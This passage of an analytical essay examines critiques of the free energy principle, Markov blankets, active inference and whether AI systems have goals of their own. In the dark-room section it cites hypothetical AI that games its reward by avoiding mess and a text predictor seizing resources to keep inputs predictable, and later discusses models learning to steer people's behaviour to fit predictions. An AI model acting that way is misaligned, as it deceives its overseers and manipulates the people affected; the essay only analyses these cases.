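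This mathematical correspondence is real, but the outside of the toy cell obeys the same equation as the inside, so by the same reasoning the outside appears to infer the inside. Ramstead and colleagues accept that internal and external states appear to infer each other. They also stipulate that by "belief" they always mean a probability density, not a belief in the everyday sense. If the surroundings have beliefs about the cell in the same sense as the cell has beliefs about them, having such beliefs does not distinguish agents from anything else.

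### When sparse coupling does not make a blanket

In "Life as we know it" (2013), Friston treated the pattern of missing influences as if it were the Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one internal state, one external state and two blanket states, all decaying at a rate of 1. Every influence that the sparse pattern permits has a strength of −2/3, and the internal and external states do not directly influence each other. The steady state they give implies that the internal and external states still have a correlation of about 0.15 when both blanket states are known.

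Even when the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, they may not be independent given its present state. An earlier state of the blanket affected both, and both may still carry a trace of it after the blanket has changed. Biehl and colleagues also constructed the reverse case, in which the inside and outside influence each other directly but are independent given the blanket because the other influences happen to balance.

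Biehl and colleagues then divided the 2013 argument into six steps and found that three do not follow. The central step, the free energy lemma, is the claim that some belief depending only on the internal states makes the flow of internal and active states a descent on free energy. They gave linear systems for which no such belief exists. If the belief may also depend on the blanket states, the lemma is trivially true, because the belief can be defined as the posterior.

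Another step in the argument is to conclude that the belief must equal the posterior because the slope of the divergence between them is zero. But a slope of zero everywhere shows only that the divergence does not change with the internal and active states. Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

Friston and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this critique in 2020. They agreed that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket and that the early papers had not made this explicit. They wrote that the principle applies only when both conditions hold. They also gave a form of the flow that satisfies both, in which no solenoidal coupling links the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones.

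Friston and colleagues replied that the size of the divergence does not matter, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slopes unchanged. That is correct for the motion, but the flow does not determine what the belief is. Suppose someone interprets the inside of the toy cell as a belief that is always 10 degrees too high, centred on 11 when the posterior is centred on 1. The divergence is then always 100 nats, and all the slopes along the path of most likely states are the same as for the correct belief. An observer therefore has to choose an interpretation, and the usual choice is the one that makes the belief true. Friston and colleagues also acknowledged that nothing guarantees a constant divergence when the belief has to take a particular mathematical form.

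They make a more important qualification in their reply, where they say the principle claims that self-organisation "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that self-organisation minimises variational free energy. This is weaker than the first premise of the free energy argument, that whatever persists behind a boundary does minimise variational free energy.

They added that the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at any moment. In the toy cell, the internal state fluctuates around *b*/2 with a variance of ½. Free energy exceeds surprisal by half a nat on average if the belief is centred on the momentary internal state, but equals surprisal if the belief is centred on the average. Biehl and colleagues agreed in their final version that their proofs do not apply to this newer proposal, and did not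 rule out that the general idea is worth pursuing.

But they noticed that the average internal state for a given blanket state is a function of the blanket state, so it is unclear why the inside, and not the blanket, should count as holding the belief. The toy cell's membrane shares 0.5 bits of information with the outside, while its actual internal state shares only 0.21. Under the blanket condition, an observer who knows the present blanket state learns nothing more about the present outside by also knowing the internal state.

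### How narrow the conditions are in linear systems

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) checked the newer derivation on the simplest systems that could satisfy it. These systems are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, so each variable returns to its average mostly by itself, with only a little influence from the others.

They found that the blanket condition holds as a first approximation but usually fails in the next, more accurate one. With one variable of each kind, decay rates of 1 and couplings of 0.1, their formula gives a leftover correlation between inside and outside of at most about 0.005, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes. The correlation grows with the square of the coupling, so the formula gives a value about a hundred times larger as the couplings approach 1, though the approximation is no longer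 reliable there.

The condition on solenoidal flow is harder to meet because it fails even in the first approximation. If different groups of states are to have no solenoidal coupling, they must influence each other equally strongly. The toy cell was built this way, with the membrane and the inside each pushing on the other with a strength of 1. In the sparse pattern, however, sensory states are supposed to influence internal states without being influenced by them. In the first approximation, that influence must therefore be zero, and so must the direct influence of active states on external ones. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. Biehl and colleagues had found the same problem without assuming weak coupling, and they doubted that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit the states in such a chain.

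Friston and colleagues answered that this chain is only a special case. Their general form allows solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states, and between internal and active ones, which restores the missing influences. Aguilera and colleagues replied that they could not see how this general form leads to a descent on free energy.

The synchronisation map, by contrast, exists in a wide range of linear systems, with or without a Markov blanket. Almost any variable correlated with both sides can link them. The existence of a map is therefore weak evidence that a system models anything.

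### Average flow and the flow of the average

Aguilera and colleagues considered another problem more serious. The derivation describes the average flow of the external states for a given blanket state, but describing how a belief changes requires a different quantity, the rate at which the most likely external state changes.

In the toy cell with *b* = 2, the external state averages 1, so its average flow is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The average flow is 0 for any other value of *b* as well. But the membrane state *b* is itself changing, at an average rate of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The most likely external state is half of *b*, so it is falling at an average rate of 0.5. Using the average flow to predict the most likely external state would wrongly suggest that it stays where it is.

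Aguilera and colleagues simulated linear systems with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and couplings of 0.1 in either direction. The predicted and actual paths separated with the noise parameter at both 0.1 and 0.001, because small errors accumulate. In their approximation, the two paths agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its surroundings without affecting them. They also gave an example of a two-variable system that spirals in towards zero while its average flow points outwards.

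They had anticipated the defence that the principle concerns only averages. On average, organisms in a population may maximise the number of genes they pass on, but we can infer little from this about what any one organism will do next, which depends on its own history.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) trace the ambiguity about the flow to earlier papers and argue that the critics misread the relation between the slopes of surprisal and of free energy. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead and colleagues argue instead that the principle applies to linear systems but tells us nothing interesting about them, because the most likely state of such a system settles to a fixed point and leaves nothing for the inside to track. They reserve the richer description for systems whose most likely external state keeps changing.

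This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes the linear systems, which were the cases in which anyone could check every step of the derivation exactly. If they are too simple to count, someone has to do the same check on more complicated systems. Ramstead and colleagues also describe the linear systems in the critique as one-dimensional, although the simulated ones had six variables.

### Are blankets common in large systems?

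Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when sparse coupling produces a blanket. They began with systems whose steady state is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and whose flow has the form that Friston and colleagues proposed. The inside and outside are then independent given the blanket if and only if

Q(ηs) H(sμ) = 0.

Q(ηs) is a table of the solenoidal couplings between external and sensory states. H(sμ) is a table showing which sensory and internal states remain statistically linked when all other states are known. For each pair of an external and an internal state, we can multiply the external state's entry in Q(ηs) by the internal state's entry in H(sμ) for the same sensory state. The condition is that these products add up to zero over all the sensory states. It holds automatically if the couplings in Q(ηs) are all zero.

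Heins and Da Costa agreed with the critics that sparse coupling alone does not guarantee a blanket. But they argued that if most entries in both tables are zero, the sums will probably vanish in a large system, because an external state and an internal state will rarely share a sensory state.

A large system need not have an exact blanket, though. If a system has 1,000 external, 1,000 sensory and 1,000 internal states, and each external and internal state is coupled to three sensory states at random, then a given external state and internal state have a 99.1% chance of sharing no sensory state. But there are a million such pairs, and about 9,000 of them would share at least one. A typical pair would satisfy the condition, but an exact blanket requires every pair to satisfy it, so this system would not have one.

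How the links are arranged in space may help more than how few there are. If states interact only with their neighbours and the boundary is thick enough, no sensory state is next to both the inside and the outside. Heins and Da Costa suggest that short-range interactions make blankets more likely, but they leave checking whether realistic models meet the conditions to future work. Aguilera and colleagues also found that two layers of blanket states can be enough when coupling is weak.

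Ramstead and colleagues go further and say that essentially all physical systems have blankets. They cite a later proof that, for a large class of systems with bell-shaped steady states, the probability of a blanket tends to one as the number of dimensions grows, and they note that a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules. The example with 1,000 states of each kind suggests that any such result must depend on how the links are arranged, as well as on their number. The proof also concerns a weakened version of the original conjecture and uses an index of how far a system departs from an exact blanket.

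Tests on small nonlinear systems have produced evidence against the defenders' position. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues studied two coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in this pair by replacing its true distribution with a bell-shaped approximation. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the true distribution from ten million simulated paths. At a coupling of 0.5, they found that the inside and outside still shared information when the blanket's state was known. At zero coupling, the inside and outside shared almost none.

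In the same paper, the authors examined networks of six on–off units, for which the distribution can be calculated exactly. They drew 10,000 random sets of connections for each setting. The blanket was perfect when the connections were symmetric and the network was in equilibrium. With asymmetric connections, information leaked across the blanket, and the leak grew as the network got further from equilibrium, which is the condition of the systems the principle was meant for. These networks are far smaller than a cell, however, and the authors say that the claim about high dimensions is still speculative.

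The researchers do not form two fixed camps. Conor Heins also co-wrote the paper on Lorenz systems, and Beren Millidge co-wrote both the 2021 critique and *On Bayesian Mechanics*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which systems matter, and direct tests on lifelike systems have been rare. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) applies such a test to spots that grow and divide in a simulated chemical reaction. According to the paper, earlier studies of organism-like patterns used other criteria and did not test for conditional independence. It also stresses that a blanket is necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading.

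### Paths instead of states

A later version of the principle avoids several of these problems by assigning probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to momentary states. Ramstead and colleagues consider it the simplest and most general version, and point out that Friston's early work already used paths. The path-based version does not assume a steady state, so it can cover things that grow, age or wander. It still divides states into four kinds and assumes that some kinds do not directly influence others.

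*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that the usual blanket is a special case of separation along paths. Considering whole paths helps with the blanket condition. The probability of a path depends on how much noise each variable would have needed to move as it did. That amount depends only on η, *s* and *a* for external and sensory states, and only on *s*, *a* and μ for active and internal states. If the noises are independent, the probability of the whole path is the product of one factor that leaves out μ and another that leaves out η. So if the starting points are also independent, the inside and outside are independent given the whole path of the blanket.

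This works for the counterexample of Biehl and colleagues, because the blanket's full history includes past values that its present state doesn't. But it requires separate sensory and active states. The toy cell's membrane is pushed from both sides, so anyone who knew its path and the push from outside would learn something about the push from inside.

In exchange, the path version has a weaker conclusion. For a given path of sensory states, the most likely path of the internal and active states makes a free energy stationary, which means roughly that it is the least surprising path available. Ramstead and colleagues say that this implies nothing about the specific form of the flow, and that many different paths may do equally well. They also define the belief as the posterior over external states, so the divergence between the two is zero and free energy equals surprisal. A system that follows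 its most likely path therefore counts as inferring its surroundings because of this definition, and the proof does not identify a separate process of inference in the system.

The path version has also influenced attempts to find blankets in data. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that labels each observed element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, so the boundary can move, as it does in a travelling wave. The algorithm may be useful for picking out objects, but it searches only for simplified descriptions of the data that have Markov blanket structure, so the boundaries it returns are not independent evidence that blankets are common.

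## Preference: whether minimising free energy amounts to having a goal

Even if the derivation works and persisting systems move as if they were reducing free energy, the free energy argument needs its second premise, that such systems infer what is happening outside them and act on preferences about it. The idea of preferences comes from active inference, a theory that Friston and others built on the same mathematics to describe how an agent chooses what to do.

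### Preferences as predictions

In active inference, an agent's model assigns probabilities to its future observations, and the agent prefers those with high probability. For example, wanting to be warm means expecting to be warm and acting to make that expectation come true. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that the theory treats both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. It quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues, in which the agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and works out which actions it most probably took.

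Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. To compare plans, the agent needs a score for observations that it has not made yet, which is called expected free energy. A common form, for a plan π, is

G(π) = E[−ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(η | o, π) ‖ q(η | π))].

E averages over the observations *o* that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, η is the hidden state of the world, and the distribution p̃ represents the agent's preferences. The first term is the expected cost, which measures how surprising the outcomes would be to an agent that expected to get what it wants. The second is the expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about η. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

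Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a small maze as their example. Cheese is in one arm, chosen at random, and an electric shock is in the other. A sign shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can't leave an arm once it enters, and it plans only one step ahead. Suppose its preferences give a probability of 0.78 to cheese, 0.02 to a shock and 0.1 to each of the sign's two readings. Entering an arm without reading the sign has an expected cost of 2.08 nats. It yields no information gain, because in the model what the agent finds there is a coin toss, so its expected free energy is also 2.08 nats. Reading the sign has an expected cost of 2.30 nats but yields 0.69 nats of information, so its expected free energy is 1.61 nats. The agent therefore reads the sign, then goes to the cheese.

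If we swap the probabilities of cheese and shock, all these figures stay the same, but the agent now reads the sign and walks to the shock. The equation works equally well with either preference.

An agent built this way has a represented goal, because p̃ specifies outcomes and helps cause the agent's choices. Its programmers put that goal there. *The Missing Reward* (2025) argues that free energy minimisation gives an agent intrinsic motivation and so can remove the need for engineers to keep designing rewards. The information gain term supports part of this claim, since the agent reads the sign without any reward for doing so, but somebody still has to choose the 0.78.

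### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the puzzle of why animals, if they minimise surprise, do not find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable happens in it. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives two similar cases from AI. A cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever its sensors register no mess may avoid looking at messy rooms. A powerful text predictor might take control of resources to ensure that it receives only predictable inputs, which Kiefer jokingly equates with active inference in a footnote.

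The standard reply is that surprisal depends on the animal's model. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and light a probability of 0.95, the animal's surprisal is 3.00 nats in the dark and 0.05 in the light, so it leaves the room. A cave fish with the opposite probabilities stays. Both animals minimise surprisal, so the difference in what they seek comes entirely from their priors.

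The reply works only if the prior resists evidence. Suppose the first animal learns by counting, and starts as if it had seen light 95 times and darkness 5 times. After 1,000 more observations of darkness, its surprisal is 0.09 nats in the dark and 2.45 in the light, so it now prefers the dark. An expectation can therefore serve as a preference only if, unlike with an ordinary prediction, the agent keeps it when observations contradict it and changes the world instead.

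Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, makes a related point in a post criticising the free energy principle. After a failed prediction, the agent can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it doesn't find out which other action would have worked. Byrnes concludes that the brain needs at least partly separate algorithms for learning to predict and learning to act, and that lumping the two together is unhelpful. Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that systems almost always implement them separately, but argues that how they work together is also worth studying.

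The free energy principle does not itself supply a prior that resists evidence. Its model describes only how often each state occurs, so an animal that spent its life in the dark would count as expecting the dark, and someone with constant back pain would count as preferring it. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, compares saying that a system prefers its usual states to saying that a ball likes to roll downhill.

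Leventov says that under active inference goals are just beliefs about the future, but he concedes that he finds the step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing. He thinks it most coherent to say that the principle only inspired active inference and does not have to explain where preferences come from. On that view, premise 2 is a separate assumption about certain systems, which the mathematics of persistence does not establish. Wolfgang Stegemann makes the same complaint less sympathetically in a comment under *AI and Agency*, a Brains video interview with Friston. He writes that the theory presupposes purpose instead of deriving it.

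### Whether the principle is empty

Byrnes objects more generally that the free energy principle is a tautology. If it is true by definition of everything that maintains its own structure, it cannot imply anything about brains that might have turned out false. He imagines a simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. The principle would apply to this organism even though it would have nothing to learn and no need for a model of possible surroundings.

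Byrnes also describes a lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. We could say that its brain learns from a reward that depends on temperature, or that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Byrnes finds the second description confusing and no more useful. Leventov replies that both descriptions impose an algorithm on the lizard, and that scientists should test which better predicts its behaviour. He prefers active inference because it is more general and includes a standard form of reward learning as a limiting case. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a framework, but if both descriptions predict the same movements, the movements cannot show that the lizard contains a prediction.

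Andrews accepts that the principle is empty but does not think this counts against it, and compares it to equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions and Vito Volterra used in 1926 for predatory fish and their prey. The equations describe fish only once someone decides that a variable stands for the number of fish, and only then can observations contradict them. Researchers have used the free energy formalism in the same way to build some models in which the brain represents the world and others in which it does not. So the formalism alone cannot settle whether a trained system has beliefs.

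Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that defenders of the free energy principle move between an empty version of it and a substantial one. The empty version is that we can redescribe any persisting system as minimising free energy. This may well be true of everything, but it does not explain how any system works. The substantial version is that systems persist because their mechanisms carry out this minimisation. This would be informative about brains, but it is false as a general claim. Williams's counterexample is the Watt governor, which uses spinning arms to regulate a steam engine. Engineers understand every part of it, and none of the parts performs variational inference. He adds that people often build AI systems that persist without such algorithms.

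A reviewer objected, fairly, that mathematical reasoning can explain things without describing mechanisms. R. A. Fisher, for instance, explained why many species have about as many males as females by showing that natural selection favours the rarer sex, whatever the biological details. But an explanation that works whatever the mechanism is cannot show that the mechanism contains beliefs or preferences, as the free energy argument needs to do.

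Critics also accuse defenders of confusing the map with the territory by treating inference in the scientist's model as inference in the system. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that they distinguish two maps. One is the scientist's model of the whole system. The other is the correspondence between the system's internal states and its surroundings, which the scientist's model describes. They call the free energy principle a map of the part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map.

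Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of a system for a given state of knowledge. This part of their reply relies on the maximum entropy principle, a rule for choosing probabilities without assuming more than one knows. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. Ramstead and colleagues show that minimising free energy is mathematically equivalent to applying this rule with suitable constraints.

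The reply answers the charge of confusion, but only by giving up what an argument for goals would need. Ramstead and colleagues write that they need not assume that a system literally performs inference, and that "What is at stake is an 'as if' description." A footnote mentions stronger, literal versions that others defend. They agree that the principle has no empirical content and that most of the explanation comes from the specific model. If that model includes preferences, the evidence for them has to come from the system being modelled.

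### Looking further ahead

Some defenders of the free energy principle want to attribute goals in the full sense to only some of the systems it covers, depending on how far ahead a system's model predicts. A hot cup of tea cools towards an end state, room temperature, but we can describe this without attributing to the tea any expectations about the effects of its actions. These defenders say the same of evolution. An animal that seeks shade before it overheats, however, seems to compare possible futures. On this view, only systems whose models include the consequences of alternative actions have agency of the human kind, and these systems minimise expected free energy as well as variational free energy.

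This dividing line would exclude the toy cell, whose equations include no alternatives. But a system need not store the generative model that describes it, so a modeller could describe a moth circling a lamp as planning several seconds ahead even if the moth contained no forecasts. The defenders themselves say only that such systems look as if they evaluate consequences. As with world models, we would have to look inside the system to find out whether it plans.

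Wilson and colleagues offer a more detailed test, intended for AI. It requires that an agent's actions be based on its own beliefs and desires, that they follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer be able to trace their causes to those internal states. An active inference agent meets these criteria by construction, because its programmers label one part of it as beliefs and another as preferences. Wilson and colleagues say that such an agent is guaranteed to be rational given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken assumptions. They do not test a trained network, which has no such labels.

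Their measure of agency is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its next observation. In the maze, it takes three values:

- At the start it is 1 bit. The agent can go left, go right or read the sign, but left and right lead to the same even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable actions.
- Inside an arm it is 0 bits, because every further action leads to the same observation.
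- After the agent has read the sign it is 1.585 bits, because all three actions now have different predictable results.

Wilson and colleagues call these levels intermediate, zero and high agency. But all three belong to the same agent in different situations, so empowerment is closer to a measure of how much control a situation allows than of what kind of system is in it. It also doesn't depend on preferences, so an agent that wants the shock has the same empowerment as one that wants the cheese. Wilson and colleagues discuss a version that includes preferences, but an agent that loves cheese always scores 0 bits on that version, because it always makes the same choices.

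Empowerment also depends on how someone describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, each observation includes the agent's position, which gives 24 possible observations, and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. The paper explains this and uses a smaller maze designed to avoid it. Anyone who used the measure on a language model would also have to choose how to describe the observations, but would have no maze to guide the choice.

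### The boundary of a language model

To apply the free energy principle to a language model, someone has to decide which of its variables are internal and which belong to the boundary. The obvious candidates for internal states are the weights (the trained parameters) and the activations.

The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. A fixed quantity has an unchanging probability distribution, so the weights are in a steady state in the same thin sense as the words in a printed book. They also satisfy the blanket condition automatically, because a constant is independent of everything else. But they have the same values whatever the user writes, so they cannot encode a belief that changes during a conversation.

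Suppose the boundary between a language model's activations and the user is the whole text of the conversation so far, with the user's words as sensory states and the model's words as active states. Apart from small numerical differences, this text and the weights determine the activations, so someone who already has the text learns nothing more about the user from the activations. The blanket condition therefore holds, but it would also hold for a program that counted commas. If the boundary is only the latest word, the condition usually fails, because the activations that the model has kept can carry information about the user that the latest word doesn't, such as a mention ten messages ago of living in Lima.

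A conversation is not a steady state either, because its text keeps growing until it ends. The path version of the principle doesn't require a steady state, and the text of a conversation is a kind of path. But the derivation covers continuous motion with random noise, so a network that produces one word at a time would need a separate argument. Even with that argument, the conclusion would still be about how to describe the conversation.

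### Whether predicting text is acting

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, choose variables on a longer timescale. They treat the text a language model learns from as its sensory states and the text it produces as its active states. Its outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out its plans, connect it to other software or pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects then appear in the text that trains later models. In the AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says they made the comparison because active inference is presented as a very general theory of agency in living systems, and language models, though not alive, are "pretty smart".

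On this account, language models already act, and they differ from animals mainly in that they hardly perceive the results. An animal sees the effects of its movements at once, whereas Kulveit and colleagues wrote that a new generation of a model was trained only about once a year. They also say that a model in use does not distinguish its own output from other input, and compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

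Some quicker feedback loops already existed in 2023. A model could search the web and read the results, or receive rewards for its outputs during training. But its actions after release mostly didn't change its weights. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to change this by training models on earlier models' outputs, on conversations with users, or continuously during use. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

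The last prediction depends on how the training works. Suppose a model estimates what share of writers will use a new spelling, and publishing the estimate influences them, so that the share becomes 0.2 plus half the estimate. If the model estimates 0.8, the share is 0.6. After retraining, it estimates 0.6, and the share falls to 0.5. Further rounds bring both numbers close to 0.4, where the estimate matches the share, although no step in the training favoured an estimate because of its effect on writers.

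A model that took its own influence into account would output about 0.18. The share would then be 0.29, which would make writers' choices more predictable and lower their average surprisal from 0.97 bits to 0.92. Ordinary training to predict the next word does not push a model towards this output, because it scores the model on text that already exists. Training by reward can credit an output for its later effects, so it is a more likely source of a drive to change the world. The free energy principle applies equally to both kinds of training, so we would have to learn about any such drive from the details of the training and from tests of the network.

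Friston does not regard language models as agents. In *Karl's Corner* (2025), an interview on the website of VERSES, a company that promotes active inference and collaborates with him, he said that an agent's model has to include the consequences of its actions so that the agent can choose between paths into the future. He said that language models can predict what will happen next but do not control it. To be an agent, in his view, a language model would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself.

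The last requirement seems too strict if taken literally, since an employee who acts on a manager's request is still an agent. A model that writes its own search queries already chooses some of its later inputs. But Friston's answer counts against the free energy argument, because he requires more of an agent than persistence behind a boundary.

Other writers use active inference to reach different conclusions about the same systems. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) uses it to explain why people mistakenly see agency in chatbots. It argues that throughout human evolution, only living, self-maintaining beings communicated fluently and responsively, so a brain that predicts well will treat fluency as a sign of an agent. Kulveit and colleagues used the same theory to argue that language models are atypical agents. We would expect this disagreement if Andrews is right that the substance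 comes from what modellers add to the formalism.

### Caring and being alive

Kiefer argues that current AI systems cannot care about anything because they are not alive. On Kiefer's account, motivation comes from the process by which living things maximise entropy under constraints, which is equivalent to minimising free energy. But Kiefer also says that a digital agent would lack motivation even if its programmers used the free energy formalism, so the formalism cannot be what distinguishes systems with motivation from those without it.

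Kiefer places the difference in the hardware, arguing that random physical fluctuations help to produce a living thing's beliefs, desires and actions. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs exactly as written. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message any other light source would carry just as well. In a footnote, Kiefer describes a stronger version of this view, on which thermodynamic and variational free energy differ only in their units. That is a substantial claim about how a system's physics relates to its beliefs, and it does not follow from the mathematics of variational free energy.

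Kiefer's view also seems hard to test by watching what a system does. In another footnote, Kiefer suggests that replacing software random numbers with physical noise would be a first step towards the right kind of hardware, though in living things the noise pervades the whole system. A language model that chose its words using physical noise would write practically the same range of texts as before, so we could not tell from its behaviour whether it had come any closer to caring.

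One can also link motivation to life without appealing to free energy. Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, starts from the fact that organisms constantly rebuild and repair themselves. Some states help an organism survive and others threaten it, so things can be good or bad for it. Heylighen thinks that feelings originate in this self-maintenance, and that today's AI systems lack it. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, also distinguishes organisms from current AI agents, which act for purposes that others impose on them. But Shea does not think that only organisms can have purposes of their own, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop in that direction.

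## Goal: a property of the system or of the observer's description

Whether an AI system has a goal of its own depends partly on what "goal" refers to. The word has at least four uses, and they refer to different things in a small neural network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network moves through mazes that contain a piece of cheese.

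- Its assigned target, the outcome that people wanted, was to reach the cheese wherever it was.
- Its training objective rewarded it for reaching the cheese. In every training maze the cheese was near the top right corner, so the score hardly distinguished heading for the cheese from heading for the corner.
- Its behavioural tendency, in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, is mixed. Sometimes it goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese is.
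- Its represented goal, if it has one, is an internal state that specifies an outcome and helps cause the network to choose actions leading to it. The researchers found eleven groups of activations that track the cheese. When they raised a single activation, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze, though not reliably.

Even the last finding leaves some doubt, because an activation that tracks the cheese could be part of the network's representation of the maze. The edit may have changed the represented location of the cheese without changing the network's goal. Determining which of the two it changed would require finding out what makes the network approach cheese at all.

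The theorems so far in this debate mostly concern assigned targets. A 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues is unusual in formally representing the goal separately, alongside the system's beliefs.

### Two machines and a good set

The theorem describes an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step the agent is in a state x and takes the action r(x). The environment is in a state y, and a rule e determines its next state y′ and a sensor value s. The agent then moves to the state u(x, s). The pair therefore changes as follows:

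(x, y) → (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

For example, a thermostat might have two states, on and off, in a room whose temperature is a whole number from 18 to 22 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heating is on and falls by one when it is off, but never leaves that range. The sensor reports "cold" at 18 or 19, "fine" at 20 and "hot" at 21 or 22. The thermostat switches on after "cold", switches off after "hot" and stays as it was after "fine".

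An observer now specifies a good set G, containing the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Suppose these are all the combinations in which the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set R, a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose the thermostat is on and the room is at 19 degrees. The room warms to 20 with the thermostat still on, then reaches 21 and the thermostat is off. The room cools to 20 with the thermostat still off, then returns to 19 with the thermostat on. Those four combinations are a regulating set, so the thermostat is a good regulator. The 1970 theorem did not cover this ordinary thermostat, which senses only the room.

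### Beliefs with a condition, goals without one

The belief map ψ assigns to each agent state the environment states that could accompany it in the regulating set:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

When the thermostat is on, the belief attributed to it is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. When it is off, the belief is that the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs have to change sensibly. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes the action a and then receives the sensor value s. Let update(B, a, s) be the set of states that the environment could now be in. The belief map is consistent if, for every x and s,

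update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

For instance, if the thermostat is on and the sensor then reads "fine", a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, so the belief attributed to it is still "19 or 20". The condition permits this, because an agent may forget information but may not rule out anything that could be true.

The normative map φ does the same for the goal:

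φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

For the thermostat, this is 19 to 21 degrees in both states. The normative map φ doesn't have to satisfy any consistency condition. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a *subjective* good regulator if its belief map ψ is consistent, ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one state x, and ψ(x) is always contained in φ(x). The last condition means that what the agent supposedly believes always implies that its supposed goal is satisfied.

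The theorem is that good regulation and subjective good regulation coincide when the maps come from R and G in this way. The proof matches the definitions part by part.

1. R is a set that the system never leaves if and only if ψ is consistent. Saying that (x, y) is in R is the same as saying that y is in ψ(x). The system stays in R if every such y leads to a y′ in ψ(u(x, s)). But the states y′ that can follow from ψ(x), given the action and the sensor value, are exactly the ones in the update, so this is the consistency condition.
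2. R is non-empty if and only if ψ(x) is non-empty for some x.
3. R lies inside G if and only if ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x.

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state. Suppose the good set is every situation in which the door is open, and the wind outside goes from calm to breezy to gusty and back to calm. The regulating set contains the open door with each kind of wind. The belief attributed to the doorstop is therefore that the door is open and the wind is calm, breezy or gusty. This belief never changes, and it would still be constant if the environment were far more complicated. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence but call the interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

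The contrasting case is a detective who eliminates possibilities. There are four suspects, A to D, and the detective must charge the culprit on the third day. On the first day, a witness reveals whether the culprit is tall, as A and B are. On the second, a footprint shows whether the culprit has large feet, as A and C do. If the regulating set includes cases in which each suspect is guilty, the attributed belief after "tall" is "A or B", and if "large" follows, it becomes "A". By the third day, the detective must be in a different state for each culprit because each requires a different charge, whereas the doorstop can manage with one state because it never has to do anything different.

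The choice of regulating set matters a good deal. A lazy detective who always charges A is also a good regulator, because the definition requires only that things go well from some starting point. The regulating set then contains only cases in which A is guilty, and the theorem attributes to the detective a constant belief that A did it, which is correct in those cases. To derive informative beliefs from the theorem, someone has to show that the system succeeds across situations that require different actions.

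### Where the theorem gets the goal

The thermostat and its room have ten combinations of states, so there are 1,024 possible good sets. From any starting point, the system ends up cycling through the same four combinations. The thermostat is therefore a good regulator for exactly the 64 good sets that contain all four. They include keeping the room between 19 and 21 degrees, never heating a room that is already at 21, and letting anything happen. If the regulating set consists of those four combinations, the attributed beliefs are the same for all 64 good sets.

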